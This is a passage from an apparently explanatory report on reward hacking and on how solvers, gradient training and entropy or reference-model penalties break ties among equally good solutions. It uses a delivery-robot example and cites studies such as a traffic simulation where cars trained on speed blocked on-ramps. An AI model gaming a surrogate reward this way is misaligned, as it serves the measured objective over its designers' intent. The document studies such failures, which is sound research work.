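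*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a tolerance for errors in the model of the environment. A reversal counts only if each model prefers a different policy by more than ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions of the next state, meaning the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any event. No reversal of that size is possible if

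1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

and no weaker limit on γ would guarantee this. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the right-hand side is 11, which allows a discount factor of up to about 0.91. At γ = 0.99 the same model error rules out only reversals larger than about 50, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 100. A small error per step therefore gives little protection over a long horizon.

Another approach is to limit optimisation strength. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised randomly generated surrogates with increasing strength in grids, trees and random MDPs. In 19.3% of experiments, the intended return ended below an earlier peak. Most of the reward pairs tested were presumably hackable, since random rewards rarely rank all policies identically, so the figure suggests that many hackable pairs do no visible damage. It is weaker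 evidence of how often surrogates written by designers fail.

The angle between two rewards in the space of visit counts measures how much they disagree, and it is zero exactly when the rewards are equivalent. If the angle is at most θ, any step within 90° − θ of the surrogate's direction also raises the intended return. This allows a stopping rule that provably avoids the late fall in intended return, but it may stop while the intended return could still rise. To use the rule, the designer needs an upper bound on the angle, which requires knowing something about how wrong the surrogate is.

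Laidlaw and his co-authors compare policies with one base policy, such as typical human driving, instead of comparing all policies with each other. They require the surrogate and intended rewards to be positively correlated over the states and actions that this base policy visits. The surrogate is hackable if one of its optimal policies has a lower intended return than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, the surrogate is average speed and the intended objective is short commutes. Trained on speed alone, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely.

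They also prove a lower bound on the intended return. Let r be the correlation, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. For any policy that stays within the states and actions the base policy visits,

intended gain ≥ (1/r) [surrogate gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where χ² measures how far the policy's visit frequencies are from those of the base policy. With r = 0.8, a surrogate gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the intended gain is at least 0.5. With χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the base policy.

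In all five test environments, optimising the surrogate without a penalty left the intended return below the base policy's. In the traffic simulation, it fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. With a penalty based on χ², it rose to about −1,150 instead. That result uses the penalty strength that gave the best intended return, and a designer who can't measure the intended objective couldn't identify that strength.

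This definition takes ties into account, unlike the original one. If several policies tie for the best surrogate return, the surrogate is hackable if any of them does worse than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition for a single optimal policy and proves that the optimal policy for its repaired surrogate does at least as well as the reference policy. When several policies are optimal, whether the surrogate is hackable under the restated definition can depend on which one the optimiser returns.

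## Which of several equally good solutions does an exact solver return?

When several solutions tie, which one an exact solver returns depends on the algorithm and on details such as the order in which the programmer listed the options. For the delivery robot's surrogate, one standard method returns either the hall or the garden, and another returns a 50/50 random choice between them.

### Choosing from a list

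The simplest solver computes a value for every option and picks the one with the largest value, an operation called argmax. In NumPy, a numerical library for Python, argmax returns the first maximum in the list, so the robot goes to whichever of the hall and the garden is listed first. MindSpore, a machine-learning library, has an argmax that may not return the first maximum on Ascend chips, according to its documentation. In Insper's *bandit answers*, a university programming exercise, students write a version that picks at random among the tied maxima.

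Taking the first maximum amounts to a lexicographic order with list position as the secondary objective. *Combinatorial Bandits for Maximum Value Reward Function under Max Value-Index Feedback* (2023) shows that a similar rule is equivalent to changing the values by tiny amounts to put earlier options slightly ahead. Some theoretical papers state their rule explicitly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) numbers all possible distributions of outcomes and selects the tied policy whose distribution has the lowest number. It also numbers the policies, but uses those numbers only to choose among policies with the same distribution, so renumbering the policies never changes the distribution of outcomes.

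Solutions that are mathematically tied may get slightly different scores on a computer, because computers round after each addition and the order of a sum can affect its last digit. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), so argmax would pick the larger one regardless of its position in the list. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect in language models that always choose the highest-scoring next piece of text. When the software processes several requests together, it may add numbers in a different order, which can change the output if the top two scores are close.

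In reinforcement learning, the tie-breaking rule can also lead to a worse policy. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives an example with two actions, worth 0.1 and 1. The learner starts with an estimate of 0 for both and always takes the action with the higher estimate. If it breaks the initial tie in favour of the worse action, that action's estimate rises above 0 and the learner never tries the other. Random tie-breaking causes this half the time, while a rule that picks the first action listed causes it whenever the worse action comes first.

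Those actions only looked tied, but real ties can also mislead a learner that tracks several objectives. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action, on a problem with three objectives. A policy's score was twice its first return minus the product of the other two. Two policies tied for best at 9, with returns of (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), and another policy scored 7. A learner that chose between the tied policies at random averaged their returns to about (7, −3, −3). That average scores 5, so the learner often settled on the policy that scored 7.

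Always taking the lower-numbered of two tied actions reduced the number of trials with this mistake by 1,493, almost 30% of the total. Always taking the higher-numbered action reduced it by 1,385. Since the two rules choose opposite actions but gave similar improvements, most of the improvement came from breaking ties consistently. With a single reward, the averaging does no harm because tied actions have the same expected return.

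Estimation errors can make near-ties resolve differently from run to run. If two actions nearly tie at each of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ possible policies, or about a million. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number with a planner that takes the first action, in a fixed order, whose estimated value is within a tolerance of the best. The tolerance is random, so an action is unlikely to fall so close to the cutoff that it qualifies on some runs but not others. With high probability, the returned policy belongs to a list whose length grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This makes the choice more repeatable, but the first action in the order may still be the one the designer likes less.

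### Corners and centres

A linear programme asks for the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints. For example:

maximise x + y subject to x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The allowed points form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every point on the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is optimal. If x and y are the shares of the robot's trips that go through the hall and through the garden, this edge contains the two tied routes and all their mixtures.

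The simplex method moves from corner to corner along edges that improve the objective. If it starts at (0, 0), raising either x or y gains 1 per unit, so it needs a rule to choose between them, such as taking the variable listed first. If it raises x first, it reaches the constraint at (1, 0) and returns that point, because moving towards (0, 1) would gain nothing. If it raises y first, it returns (0, 1) for the same reason.

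An interior-point method stays inside the triangle. It adds a barrier term that falls to minus infinity at the boundary, then gradually reduces the term's weight, μ. In this example it maximises

x + y + μ[ln x + ln y + ln(1 − x − y)]

Swapping x and y doesn't change this expression, so its maximum has x = y. Both are about 0.459 when μ = 0.1 and 0.495 when μ = 0.01, and they approach 0.5 as μ shrinks to zero. The objective is the same at every point on the optimal edge, so only the barrier distinguishes them, and ln x + ln y is largest in the middle. This midpoint is the analytic centre of the optimal face (the set of all optimal points), and for the robot it means choosing either option with equal probability.

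The centre also depends on how the designer writes the constraints. The extra constraint x ≤ 1 rules nothing out, but it adds ln(1 − x) to the barrier and moves the answer to (1/3, 2/3), unless the solver removes the constraint first.

Many users never see the centre because the solver follows the interior-point method with crossover, which moves the solution to a corner. *Concurrent Crossover for PDHG* (2025) reports that users rarely turn crossover off. Corner solutions have most variables at their limits, and the simplex method can update them quickly after small changes to the problem. Which corner a user gets is still a side effect of the method. The method in *From an Interior Point to a Corner Point* (2021), for example, reaches a corner by slightly perturbing the objective.

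The newer primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG) suits graphics processors and has no built-in tendency to end at corners or centres. In the example, its basic version changes x and y by equal amounts at each step unless one of them hits zero. If x starts 0.2 above y and neither hits zero, the method ends at (0.6, 0.4). So the starting point affects the answer, as it can in gradient training.

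Rothberg (2025), in *Backing PDHG into a Corner*, tried to make the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG) return a corner of the optimal face by optimising a second, random objective over that face. This is a lexicographic order whose second objective serves only to break ties. Rothberg tested 63 large problems that appeared to have many optimal solutions, and the second stage finished within an hour on 54 of them. On those 54, it typically took about four times as many steps as the original solve. Rothberg suggests that PDHG finds an arbitrary point on a large face more easily than a particular one, so breaking ties can take more work than finding an optimum. He found interior-point methods much less sensitive to the choice of objective.

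### Ranked objectives in commercial solvers

Designers can replace these accidental rules with a ranking of objectives. Gurobi's *Multiple Objectives* and IBM's *Solving multiple objective problems* describe how the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX apply such a ranking. Both solvers eliminate solutions in one pass per priority level, starting with the highest, and can let later passes slightly worsen the results on earlier objectives.

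In linear programmes, both solvers protect an earlier objective by fixing some of the variables. A variable's reduced cost is the rate at which the objective would worsen if the variable moved off its limit. If this rate is above the tolerance (10⁻⁶ by default in Gurobi), the solver fixes the variable where it is. Once the first pass has chosen the hall, moving trips to the garden loses no deliveries, but moving them to the cellar loses 0.05 deliveries per trip. The solver therefore fixes the cellar's share at zero and lets the garden's share vary, so a second pass for damage can move every trip to the garden.

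The tolerance in this method limits how much the first objective can worsen per unit increase in a variable, so the total loss can exceed it. In *Apparent bug using degradation in hierarchical multi objectives*, a user named Luiz asked Gurobi to minimise x + y and then x, subject to 2x + y ≥ 10, with a tolerance of 1. The first pass gave (5, 0), with a total of 5. Luiz expected the second pass to stop at (4, 2), with a total of 6, but it went to (0, 10), with a total of 10. Raising y by 1 lets x fall by 0.5, so the total rises by 0.5. Because this is below the tolerance, Gurobi left y free, and the second pass raised it until x reached 0.

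Gurobi's staff replied that this was the intended behaviour. If some variables must be whole numbers, Gurobi instead adds a constraint on the earlier objective's value, which gives (4, 2). Adding a dummy whole-number variable triggers this method, though the method can be much slower.

Even the constraint method varies between solvers. According to *Further features*, the open-source solver HiGHS always uses a constraint and applies the tighter of the designer's absolute and relative tolerances. Gurobi applies the looser one. If the first pass minimises a cost to 100, with an absolute tolerance of 20 and a relative tolerance of 0, Gurobi's next pass can accept a cost of 120, but HiGHS's can accept only 100. Gurobi's constraint also includes any permitted optimality gap. If the designer lets the first pass stop within 1% of the best possible cost, the next pass can accept 101 even when the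 first found the exact optimum of 100 and both tolerances are zero.

### Assuming the best or the worst

Sometimes a designer chooses the surrogate but can't control how the optimiser breaks ties. Bilevel optimisation studies problems of this kind, in which a leader sets the conditions and a follower then optimises their own objective. Principal-agent models in economics have the same structure, as when an employer sets the pay and a worker responds to it. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives two conventions for ties: the follower picks the tied option that is best for the leader (optimistic) or worst for the leader (pessimistic).

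Suppose the robot's designer can choose between two surrogates, "deliver" and "avoid damage". The last two columns give the resulting value of the intended objective, which counts one delivery as worth 50 units of damage.

| Surrogate | Best routes under the surrogate | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | Hall and garden | 46.5 | 44.5 |
| Avoid damage | Cellar | 45 | 45 |

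An optimistic designer chooses "deliver" and a pessimistic one chooses "avoid damage". Neither convention predicts what a particular solver will do. For instance, the coin toss from an interior-point method would be worth 45.5.

The optimistic convention is easier to work with. According to *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025), an optimistic problem can often be reduced to a single optimisation, while a pessimistic one effectively has three levels because the solver must also find the worst tied response. Aussel, Salas and Schmidt (2026), in *Are Single-Leader-Multi-Follower Problems Particular Cases of Bilevel Optimization?*, show that with several followers the pessimistic problem belongs to a harder complexity class than the optimistic one, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. This gap does not exist with one follower. *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025) says that optimisation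 researchers have favoured the optimistic form because it is simpler, while the pessimistic form is more common in game theory.

Simplicity gives a designer little reason to expect ties to break favourably, because an optimiser that has only the surrogate cannot account for the designer's other preferences. A surrogate is safe under any tie-breaking rule only if its pessimistic value equals the best achievable intended value.

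Optimism is more reasonable if the designer can adjust the surrogate. Any penalty above 0 and below 0.05 per unit of damage makes the garden the robot's only best route. But suppose that measuring damage reduces the designer's utility by an amount equal to the penalty. A pessimistic designer then has no best choice, because a smaller positive penalty is always better, but at exactly zero the designer must again assume that the robot takes the hall. Pessimistic problems therefore need stronger assumptions to guarantee that a solution exists.

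### Removing ties with a margin

A tiny penalty is enough in exact arithmetic, but rounding or estimation errors can cancel it. Gurobi's documentation warns that an objective with a weight below 10⁻⁶ may have no effect in a weighted sum. A safer approach, used in work on reward design and on policy teaching, where one party adjusts another's rewards to induce a chosen policy, is to require a margin m:

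J(π*) ≥ J(π) + m for every other deterministic policy π

Here J is the return under the surrogate and π* is the intended policy. The condition can't cover random policies, because one that follows π* almost all the time has almost the same return. If the optimiser's estimate of each return is wrong by less than m/2, π* still has the highest estimated return.

Suppose the robot's reward is delivery minus w times damage. The garden's return is then 2w higher than the hall's and 0.05 − w higher than the cellar's. A larger w widens the first gap but narrows the second, so the smaller gap is largest when both equal 1/30 (about 0.033), at w = 1/60. The garden then still ranks first despite errors of up to about 0.017 in each estimated return. Multiplying the whole reward by 10 would increase this margin tenfold, but also the errors from unlucky trips.

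The designer could create a margin of any size by adding a bonus for taking the garden route, but only if they already knew which route was right. If the follower were a paid worker, a margin of m would also cost the employer m per trip.

Maintaining a given margin requires larger penalties in long tasks because rarely visited states have little effect on the return. If a policy differs from the intended one only in a state that the robot reaches on one run in 1,000, a margin of 0.01 requires a penalty of about 10 in that state, ignoring discounting.

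Vamplew and colleagues found that a very small margin can be enough in a simple problem. When they lowered one reward by 0.0001, only one of the two tied policies remained optimal, and the learner found it in almost all trials, even with random tie-breaking. Their problem had only three states and no randomness in its rewards, so this margin may be far too small for a noisier task.

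## Which of several equally good solutions does gradient training reach?

Gradient training starts from initial parameter values and repeatedly changes them in a direction that improves the objective. When several solutions are equally good, the one it reaches depends on the starting values, how the optimiser turns gradients into steps, and how the model's outputs depend on its parameters. Researchers call a training method's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others its implicit bias.

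### One equation in two unknowns

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs, and its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and target 5. Least squares minimises

(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)²

Every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 gives the minimum loss of zero. If e is the current error, w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, the partial derivatives of the loss are 2e for w₁ and 4e for w₂, so gradient descent always changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁. From (0, 0) it moves through points of the form (t, 2t) and stops where t + 4t = 5, at (1, 2). From (3, 0) it moves through (3 + t, 2t) and stops where 3 + 5t = 5, at (3.4, 0.8). Gradient descent reaches the solution nearest its start because it moves along the direction (1, 2), which is perpendicular to the line of solutions. When it starts from (0, 0), the nearest solution is also the one of smallest length.

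A method that uses only the signs of the partial derivatives changes both weights by the same amount. From zero, it moves along (t, t) and meets the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 where 3t = 5, at about (1.67, 1.67), provided its steps shrink so that it doesn't keep jumping across the line. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest partial derivative, here w₂, and ends at (0, 2.5). A multiplicative method scales each weight by an exponential of its partial derivative. From (1, 1), it moves along (s, s²) and meets the line where s + 2s² = 5, at about (1.35, 1.82).

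| Method | Start | Solution | Prediction for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 |
| Signs only | (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 0) | (0, 2.5) | 0 |
| Multiplicative | (1, 1) | (1.35, 1.82) | 1.35 |

All five solutions predict 5 for the training input, but they disagree about a new one.

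*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves the general version for linear models whose loss has a single best prediction for each example, as squared loss does. If gradient descent reaches zero loss, it reaches the zero-loss solution nearest its start. This holds for any step size, and also when training on random subsets of the data, because every gradient is a combination of the training inputs. The multiplicative method belongs to a family called mirror descent. Each method in the family has its own measure of distance and reaches the zero-loss solution nearest its start by that measure.

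Not every optimiser follows such a rule. The sign method above reaches the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, but only because both partial derivatives keep the same sign throughout. When Gunasekar and colleagues ran a related method on two equations in three unknowns, its solution depended on the step size and, even with tiny steps, wasn't the nearest by the method's own measure of distance. They also found that some forms of momentum, which carry part of the previous step into the next, change the solution that mirror descent reaches.

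The solution also depends on how the model's weights are parameterized. Suppose w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and gradient descent trains the u's instead of the w's. The positive solutions are the same as before, but each gradient step now changes a weight in proportion to its current size, so with tiny steps the weights follow the multiplicative path. Starting with both weights at 0.0001 leads to about (0.016, 2.49), which gives the first input almost no weight. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) studies deeper models of this kind. It treats gradient descent on their parameters as mirror descent on the weights plus an error, and its bound on that error shrinks with the square of the step size.

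### Maximum-margin classifiers

Classification is different because the usual losses have no finite minimum. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, and its training data are a positive example at (1, 2) and a negative one at (−1, −2). Under the exponential loss, both examples have the same loss,

exp(−(w₁ + 2w₂))

Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ > 0 classify both examples correctly, and doubling those weights always lowers the loss further, so no weights minimize it. The loss approaches zero along every such direction, so the directions tie in the limit. The direction that training reaches determines how the classifier treats new inputs.

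Gradient descent again moves along (1, 2). The weights grow without limit, so their direction approaches (1, 2) from any starting point. In that direction, the boundary between the classes is √5, or about 2.24, from each example, which is the largest possible distance. The sign method approaches the direction (1, 1) instead, which gives a distance of about 2.12. Gradient descent's classifier labels a new input at (3, −2) negative, while the sign method's classifier labels it positive.

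Examples far from the boundary lose their influence. If the data also included a positive example at (6, 0), weights of (t, 2t) would give it a score of 6t, compared with 5t for the example at (1, 2). Its weight in the gradient relative to the example at (1, 2) would be exp(−t), which approaches zero as t grows.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for almost all datasets a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest examples as far from the boundary as possible. This holds from any starting point, provided the steps are small enough and the loss falls roughly exponentially as an example's score rises, as the exponential and logistic losses do. For the exponential loss, Gunasekar and colleagues extend the result to a family of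 optimisers called steepest descent, each of which maximises the margin relative to its own measure of the weights' size. Gradient descent uses the weights' length, coordinate descent uses the sum of absolute weights, and a sign method whose steps scale with the gradient uses the largest absolute weight.

These results hold in the limit, which training may never get near. In the example, with a step size of 1, weights that start at (3, 0) reach only about (5.5, 5.0) after a million steps, because the gradient shrinks as fast as the loss. The classifier still labels (3, −2) as positive, and changing that would take about 10²⁰ steps. So in a run of realistic length, the starting point can still break the tie.

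### Adam and deep networks

Most deep learning uses Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each partial derivative by a running average of its typical size. If the gradients change slowly, this ratio is close to 1 or −1, so Adam behaves much like the sign method. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that in linear logistic regression, Adam approaches the same kind of classifier as the sign method, with the largest margin relative to the largest weight.

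That result assumes that every step uses the whole dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam can behave differently when each step uses a single example, and constructs datasets on which it reaches gradient descent's maximum-margin classifier instead. The reason may be that Adam divides a running average of the gradient by its root mean square. Suppose one example in 100 has a partial derivative of 1 for some weight and the rest have 0. With the whole dataset, the average and the root mean square are both 0.01, so their ratio is 1. With single examples, the long-run average is still 0.01, but the root mean square is 0.1, so the ratio is 0.1. Changing only Adam's batch size may therefore change how it breaks ties. The sign-based method Signum keeps the same bias at every batch size.

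AdaGrad, an older adaptive method, has no simple rule of this kind. Gunasekar and colleagues show that its limit depends on the starting point and the step size, even under the exponential loss. They also cite 2017 experiments by Wilson and others in which adaptive methods tended to do worse on new data than non-adaptive ones, although both reached a global minimum of the training loss.

Beyond linear models, the results are weaker. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports that gradient descent keeps its maximum-margin bias in fully connected deep networks without nonlinearities, under the exponential loss. *Position* (2026) describes a 2020 extension by Lyu and Li to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Lyu and Li also observed growing margins in networks trained on MNIST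 and CIFAR images, but a growing margin may not reach its maximum. For models that multiply two trained matrices, Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that the limit is a stationary point of a margin problem, which may not be the best solution, and their proof assumes that the parameters and gradients settle into fixed directions. None of these results predicts which solution a large network trained with Adam will reach.

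### Tied actions in a policy

A reinforcement learner's training data depend on its current policy, so its implicit bias can take other forms. A softmax policy gives each action a a score θₐ and chooses it with probability

πₐ = exp(θₐ) / Σ_b exp(θ_b)

For a single decision, let qₐ be the expected reward of action a and J the policy's return. The exact policy gradient is then

∂J/∂θₐ = πₐ(qₐ − J)

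Suppose the delivery robot starts by taking the hall on 40% of trips, the garden on 20% and the cellar on 40%, and its reward is "deliver". The hall and the garden both have q = 0.95, so the bracket is the same for both. The hall's probability is twice the garden's, so its score rises twice as fast. As the gap between their scores grows, the hall's probability increases relative to the garden's, which makes the hall's score rise faster still. With a step size of 1, the policy changes as follows.

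| Steps (approximate) | Hall | Garden | Cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 430 | 81% | 16% | 3% |
| 1,900 | 90% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 200,000 | 99% | 1% | Below 0.01% |

As training continues, the hall's probability approaches 1. With very small steps, training leaves two quantities unchanged: the sum of the three scores and the difference exp(−θ_garden) − exp(−θ_hall). The cellar's score falls without limit, so the sum of the other two must rise without limit. The difference starts above zero, which keeps the garden's score below a fixed bound, so only the hall's score can keep rising. A preference that came from a random starting point therefore becomes total, although it never affected the reward. If the two routes had started with equal probabilities, they would have stayed equal.

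The natural policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not its scores. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that for a softmax policy this becomes a multiplicative update. With step size η, the new probability of each action is proportional to

πₐ exp(ηqₐ)

Each update multiplies the weights on the hall and the garden by the same factor, exp(0.95η), so their ratio stays at 2 to 1 while the cellar's share shrinks. The robot ends up taking the hall on two thirds of its trips.

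In a longer task, the update uses each action's value under the current policy. Two actions that tie under the best policy may have different values earlier in training, so the ratio of their probabilities can drift at first. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, prove that training still converges to a single optimal policy for any constant step size, and that every tied optimal action keeps a positive probability. Earlier proofs mostly covered the return, which can converge even if the policy keeps moving among tied optima. The theorem also covers projected Q-ascent, which adds a multiple of each action's value to its probability and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. This method preserves the difference between tied actions' probabilities instead of their ratio, and it stops after finitely many steps. With a step size of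 1, the robot would stop after 12 steps.

In *Homotopic Policy Mirror Descent*, Li, Lan and Zhao (2022) add to the multiplicative update a penalty for distance from the uniform policy. The penalty works like the entropy bonuses common in practice, except that its weight is reduced to zero during training. They prove that the policy converges to the optimal policy with the highest entropy, which divides its choices equally among the optimal actions in each state. With one of their parameter schedules, each update multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between two tied actions' probabilities by a constant below 1. If the constant is 0.9, a ratio of 2 falls to about 1.27 after ten updates and 1.09 after twenty.

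| Method | Hall | Garden | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 100% | 0% | 3 |
| Natural policy gradient | 67% | 33% | 2.33 |
| Projected Q-ascent | 60% | 40% | 2.2 |
| Homotopic policy mirror descent | 50% | 50% | 2 |

The last method produces the same even split as the interior-point solver, and its result does not depend on the starting point. But none of the four methods selects the garden route that the designer wants.

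### How sampling noise breaks a tie

In practice, a learner estimates its gradient from sampled actions, and the noise can break a tie that exact updates would preserve. Suppose the robot can take only the hall or the garden, chooses each with probability 1/2, and always delivers. A standard estimate for the natural policy gradient divides the reward by the probability of the chosen action and assigns zero to the other action. On average, this estimate is correct and favours neither route.

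But the robot learns from one trip at a time. If it takes the hall first, the estimate is 1/0.5 = 2 for the hall and 0 for the garden. With a step size of 1, the odds of taking the hall are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 0.88. The next trip will probably also go through the hall, raising the probability to 0.96, and after two more such trips it is above 0.99. Multiplying the probabilities of taking the hall on every trip after the first gives about an 82% chance that the robot never uses the garden. Half of all runs start with the garden instead and favour that route, so the average over many runs is still an even split, although almost no individual run ends with one.

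Sampling affects the ordinary policy gradient less severely. Let p be the probability of taking the hall. Each trip through the hall widens the gap between the scores by 2η(1 − p), and each trip through the garden narrows it by 2ηp. These changes cancel on average, so the gap wanders at random. When p is near 0 or 1, the gap changes slowly, and the policy can stay close to one route for a long time before moving back toward the other.

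Smaller steps weaken both effects. Subtracting the average reward before each update would remove them in this example, because every trip earns exactly the average. With a delivery chance of 0.95, some noise would remain, since a failed trip would count against whichever route the robot took.

### States that training never visits

Policies can also tie because they differ only in situations that don't affect the training return. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) study how gradient training behaves in this case in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*. The goal is to bring a system's state to zero, and the cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the states along the way. A controller is a matrix that turns the current state into a correction. Training uses only a few starting states, so many controllers have the same minimal training cost but act differently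 from other starting states.

In a two-dimensional version, the state is a pair of numbers that swap places at every step unless the controller intervenes. Training always starts at (1, 0). An optimal controller must cancel this state immediately, after which the system stays at zero. It never reaches (0, 1), so what the controller would do there doesn't affect the training cost.

Gradient training begins with a controller that does nothing, so on the first run the system moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the gradient includes a correction for both states. For runs of two steps, with the learning rate that Razin and colleagues analyse, a single update gives a controller that cancels (1, 0) completely and removes half of (0, 1). This minimises the training cost, so learning stops. For runs of eight steps, the controller removes 80% of (0, 1), because the first run visits that state more often.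 If the uncontrolled system stayed at (1, 0), the system would never reach (0, 1) during training, and the final controller would do nothing there.

The optimal controller with the smallest weights also does nothing at (0, 1). So gradient training doesn't reach the smallest solution here, even when the weights start at zero, although it does in least squares. The two cases differ because the controller determines which states it learns from.

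Razin and colleagues also prove that some improvement on starting states not seen in training is typical for randomly generated systems. The proof covers only the first update, and for systems with five dimensions and runs of five steps, the guaranteed reduction in expected error is only about 1.5 parts in 100 billion. In their experiments with systems of that size, full training substantially reduced the error for random systems and for "shift" systems, which generalise the swapping example, but did not reduce it for systems that stay in place.

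The researchers then trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum and to fly a simulated quadcopter. An untrained controller lets both fall, so early training visits low positions. The trained controllers worked almost perfectly from unseen starting positions below those used in training. To confirm that the training objective didn't require success from unseen starts, the researchers changed it to reward going to the wrong place from them. The resulting controllers still did well from the training starts but failed from the unseen ones.

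A designer can therefore also influence how a tie is broken by choosing the starting states. Razin and colleagues suggest selecting them so that training visits more of the states that matter later, but they leave a practical method to future work.

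## How do entropy bonuses and reference-model penalties break ties?

An entropy bonus raises the objective when a policy spreads its choices. A reference-model penalty lowers it when the policy moves away from a reference model, which in fine-tuning is usually the model that training started from. As the weight on either term shrinks towards zero, the term eventually affects only ties. The entropy bonus then makes the policy choose each tied option with equal probability, while the penalty keeps the options' relative probabilities the same as in the reference model. Neither method takes into account which tied option the designer would prefer.

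### The regularised optimum

Let R(y) be the expected reward of option y, which may be a route or a complete answer to a question. The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy π and the reference model π_ref,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

This is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

J(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

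where β is the weight of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β KL(π‖G)

Only the divergence from G depends on the policy π, and it is zero only when π = G, so G is the unique optimum. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had published this form by 2007, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

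With rewards measured relative to the best reward R_max, each option has weight π_ref(y) exp(−(R_max − R(y))/β). As β approaches zero, the exponential stays at 1 for every optimal option and approaches zero for all others, so the policy approaches the reference model restricted to the optimal set and rescaled. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that, for rewards of 0 or 1, this limit has the smallest divergence from the reference model of all policies that are always correct. For small β, the penalty therefore works like a lexicographic order, with return as the primary objective and closeness to the reference model as the secondary one.

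An entropy bonus adds β times the policy's entropy, −Σ π(y) ln π(y), to the expected reward. The resulting objective differs only by a constant from one with a penalty whose reference model is uniform, so the optimal policy is proportional to exp(R(y)/β). As β approaches zero, this policy splits probability evenly among the outputs tied for the highest reward.

Suppose the delivery robot's reference model takes the hall on 90% of trips, the garden on 9% and the cellar on 1%, and the robot is rewarded for delivering.

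| Regulariser | β | Hall | Garden | Cellar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 0.1 | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.3% |
| Entropy bonus | Limit at 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Reference penalty | 0.1 | 90.4% | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| Reference penalty | 0.01 | 90.9% | 9.1% | Below 0.01% |
| Reference penalty | Limit at 0 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% |

The reference-model penalty breaks the tie in favor of the route the starting model already took more often. Expected damage in the limit is 2.82 with the penalty and 2 with the entropy bonus. If the designer uses both terms with equal weights, the hall's tenfold advantage under the starting model shrinks to its square root, about 3.2, and the robot takes the hall on 76% of trips in the limit.

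In longer tasks, both rules apply to complete sequences of actions. Suppose a language model can begin an answer in two ways that its reference model considers equally likely. The reference model finishes correctly half the time after one opening and 5% of the time after the other. Either opening can lead to a reward of 1, so they tie. The step-by-step version of the formula in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) weights each opening by how well the reference model would continue from it, and in the limit 91% of answers start with the easier opening. An entropy bonus has a similar side effect. If the garden path later forks into two equally good branches, the trips are divided evenly among three complete routes in the limit, so two thirds of them go through the garden.

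The penalised optimum can't include any output that has zero probability under the reference model, because the divergence would be infinite. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that if the reference model never answers a question correctly, the penalised optimum is the reference model itself.

### A secondary objective against the regulariser

If the designer again subtracts w per unit of expected damage from the reward, the garden leads the hall by 2w, so under the reference penalty

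G(garden)/G(hall) = 0.1 × exp(2w/β)

The garden overtakes the hall only if exp(2w/β) exceeds 10, so w must be more than about 1.15β. For w = 0.01, β must be below about 0.0087.

| β, with w = 0.01 | Hall | Garden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86% | 13% |
| 0.02 | 78% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 42% |
| 0.005 | 15% | 85% |
| 0.003 | 1% | 99% |

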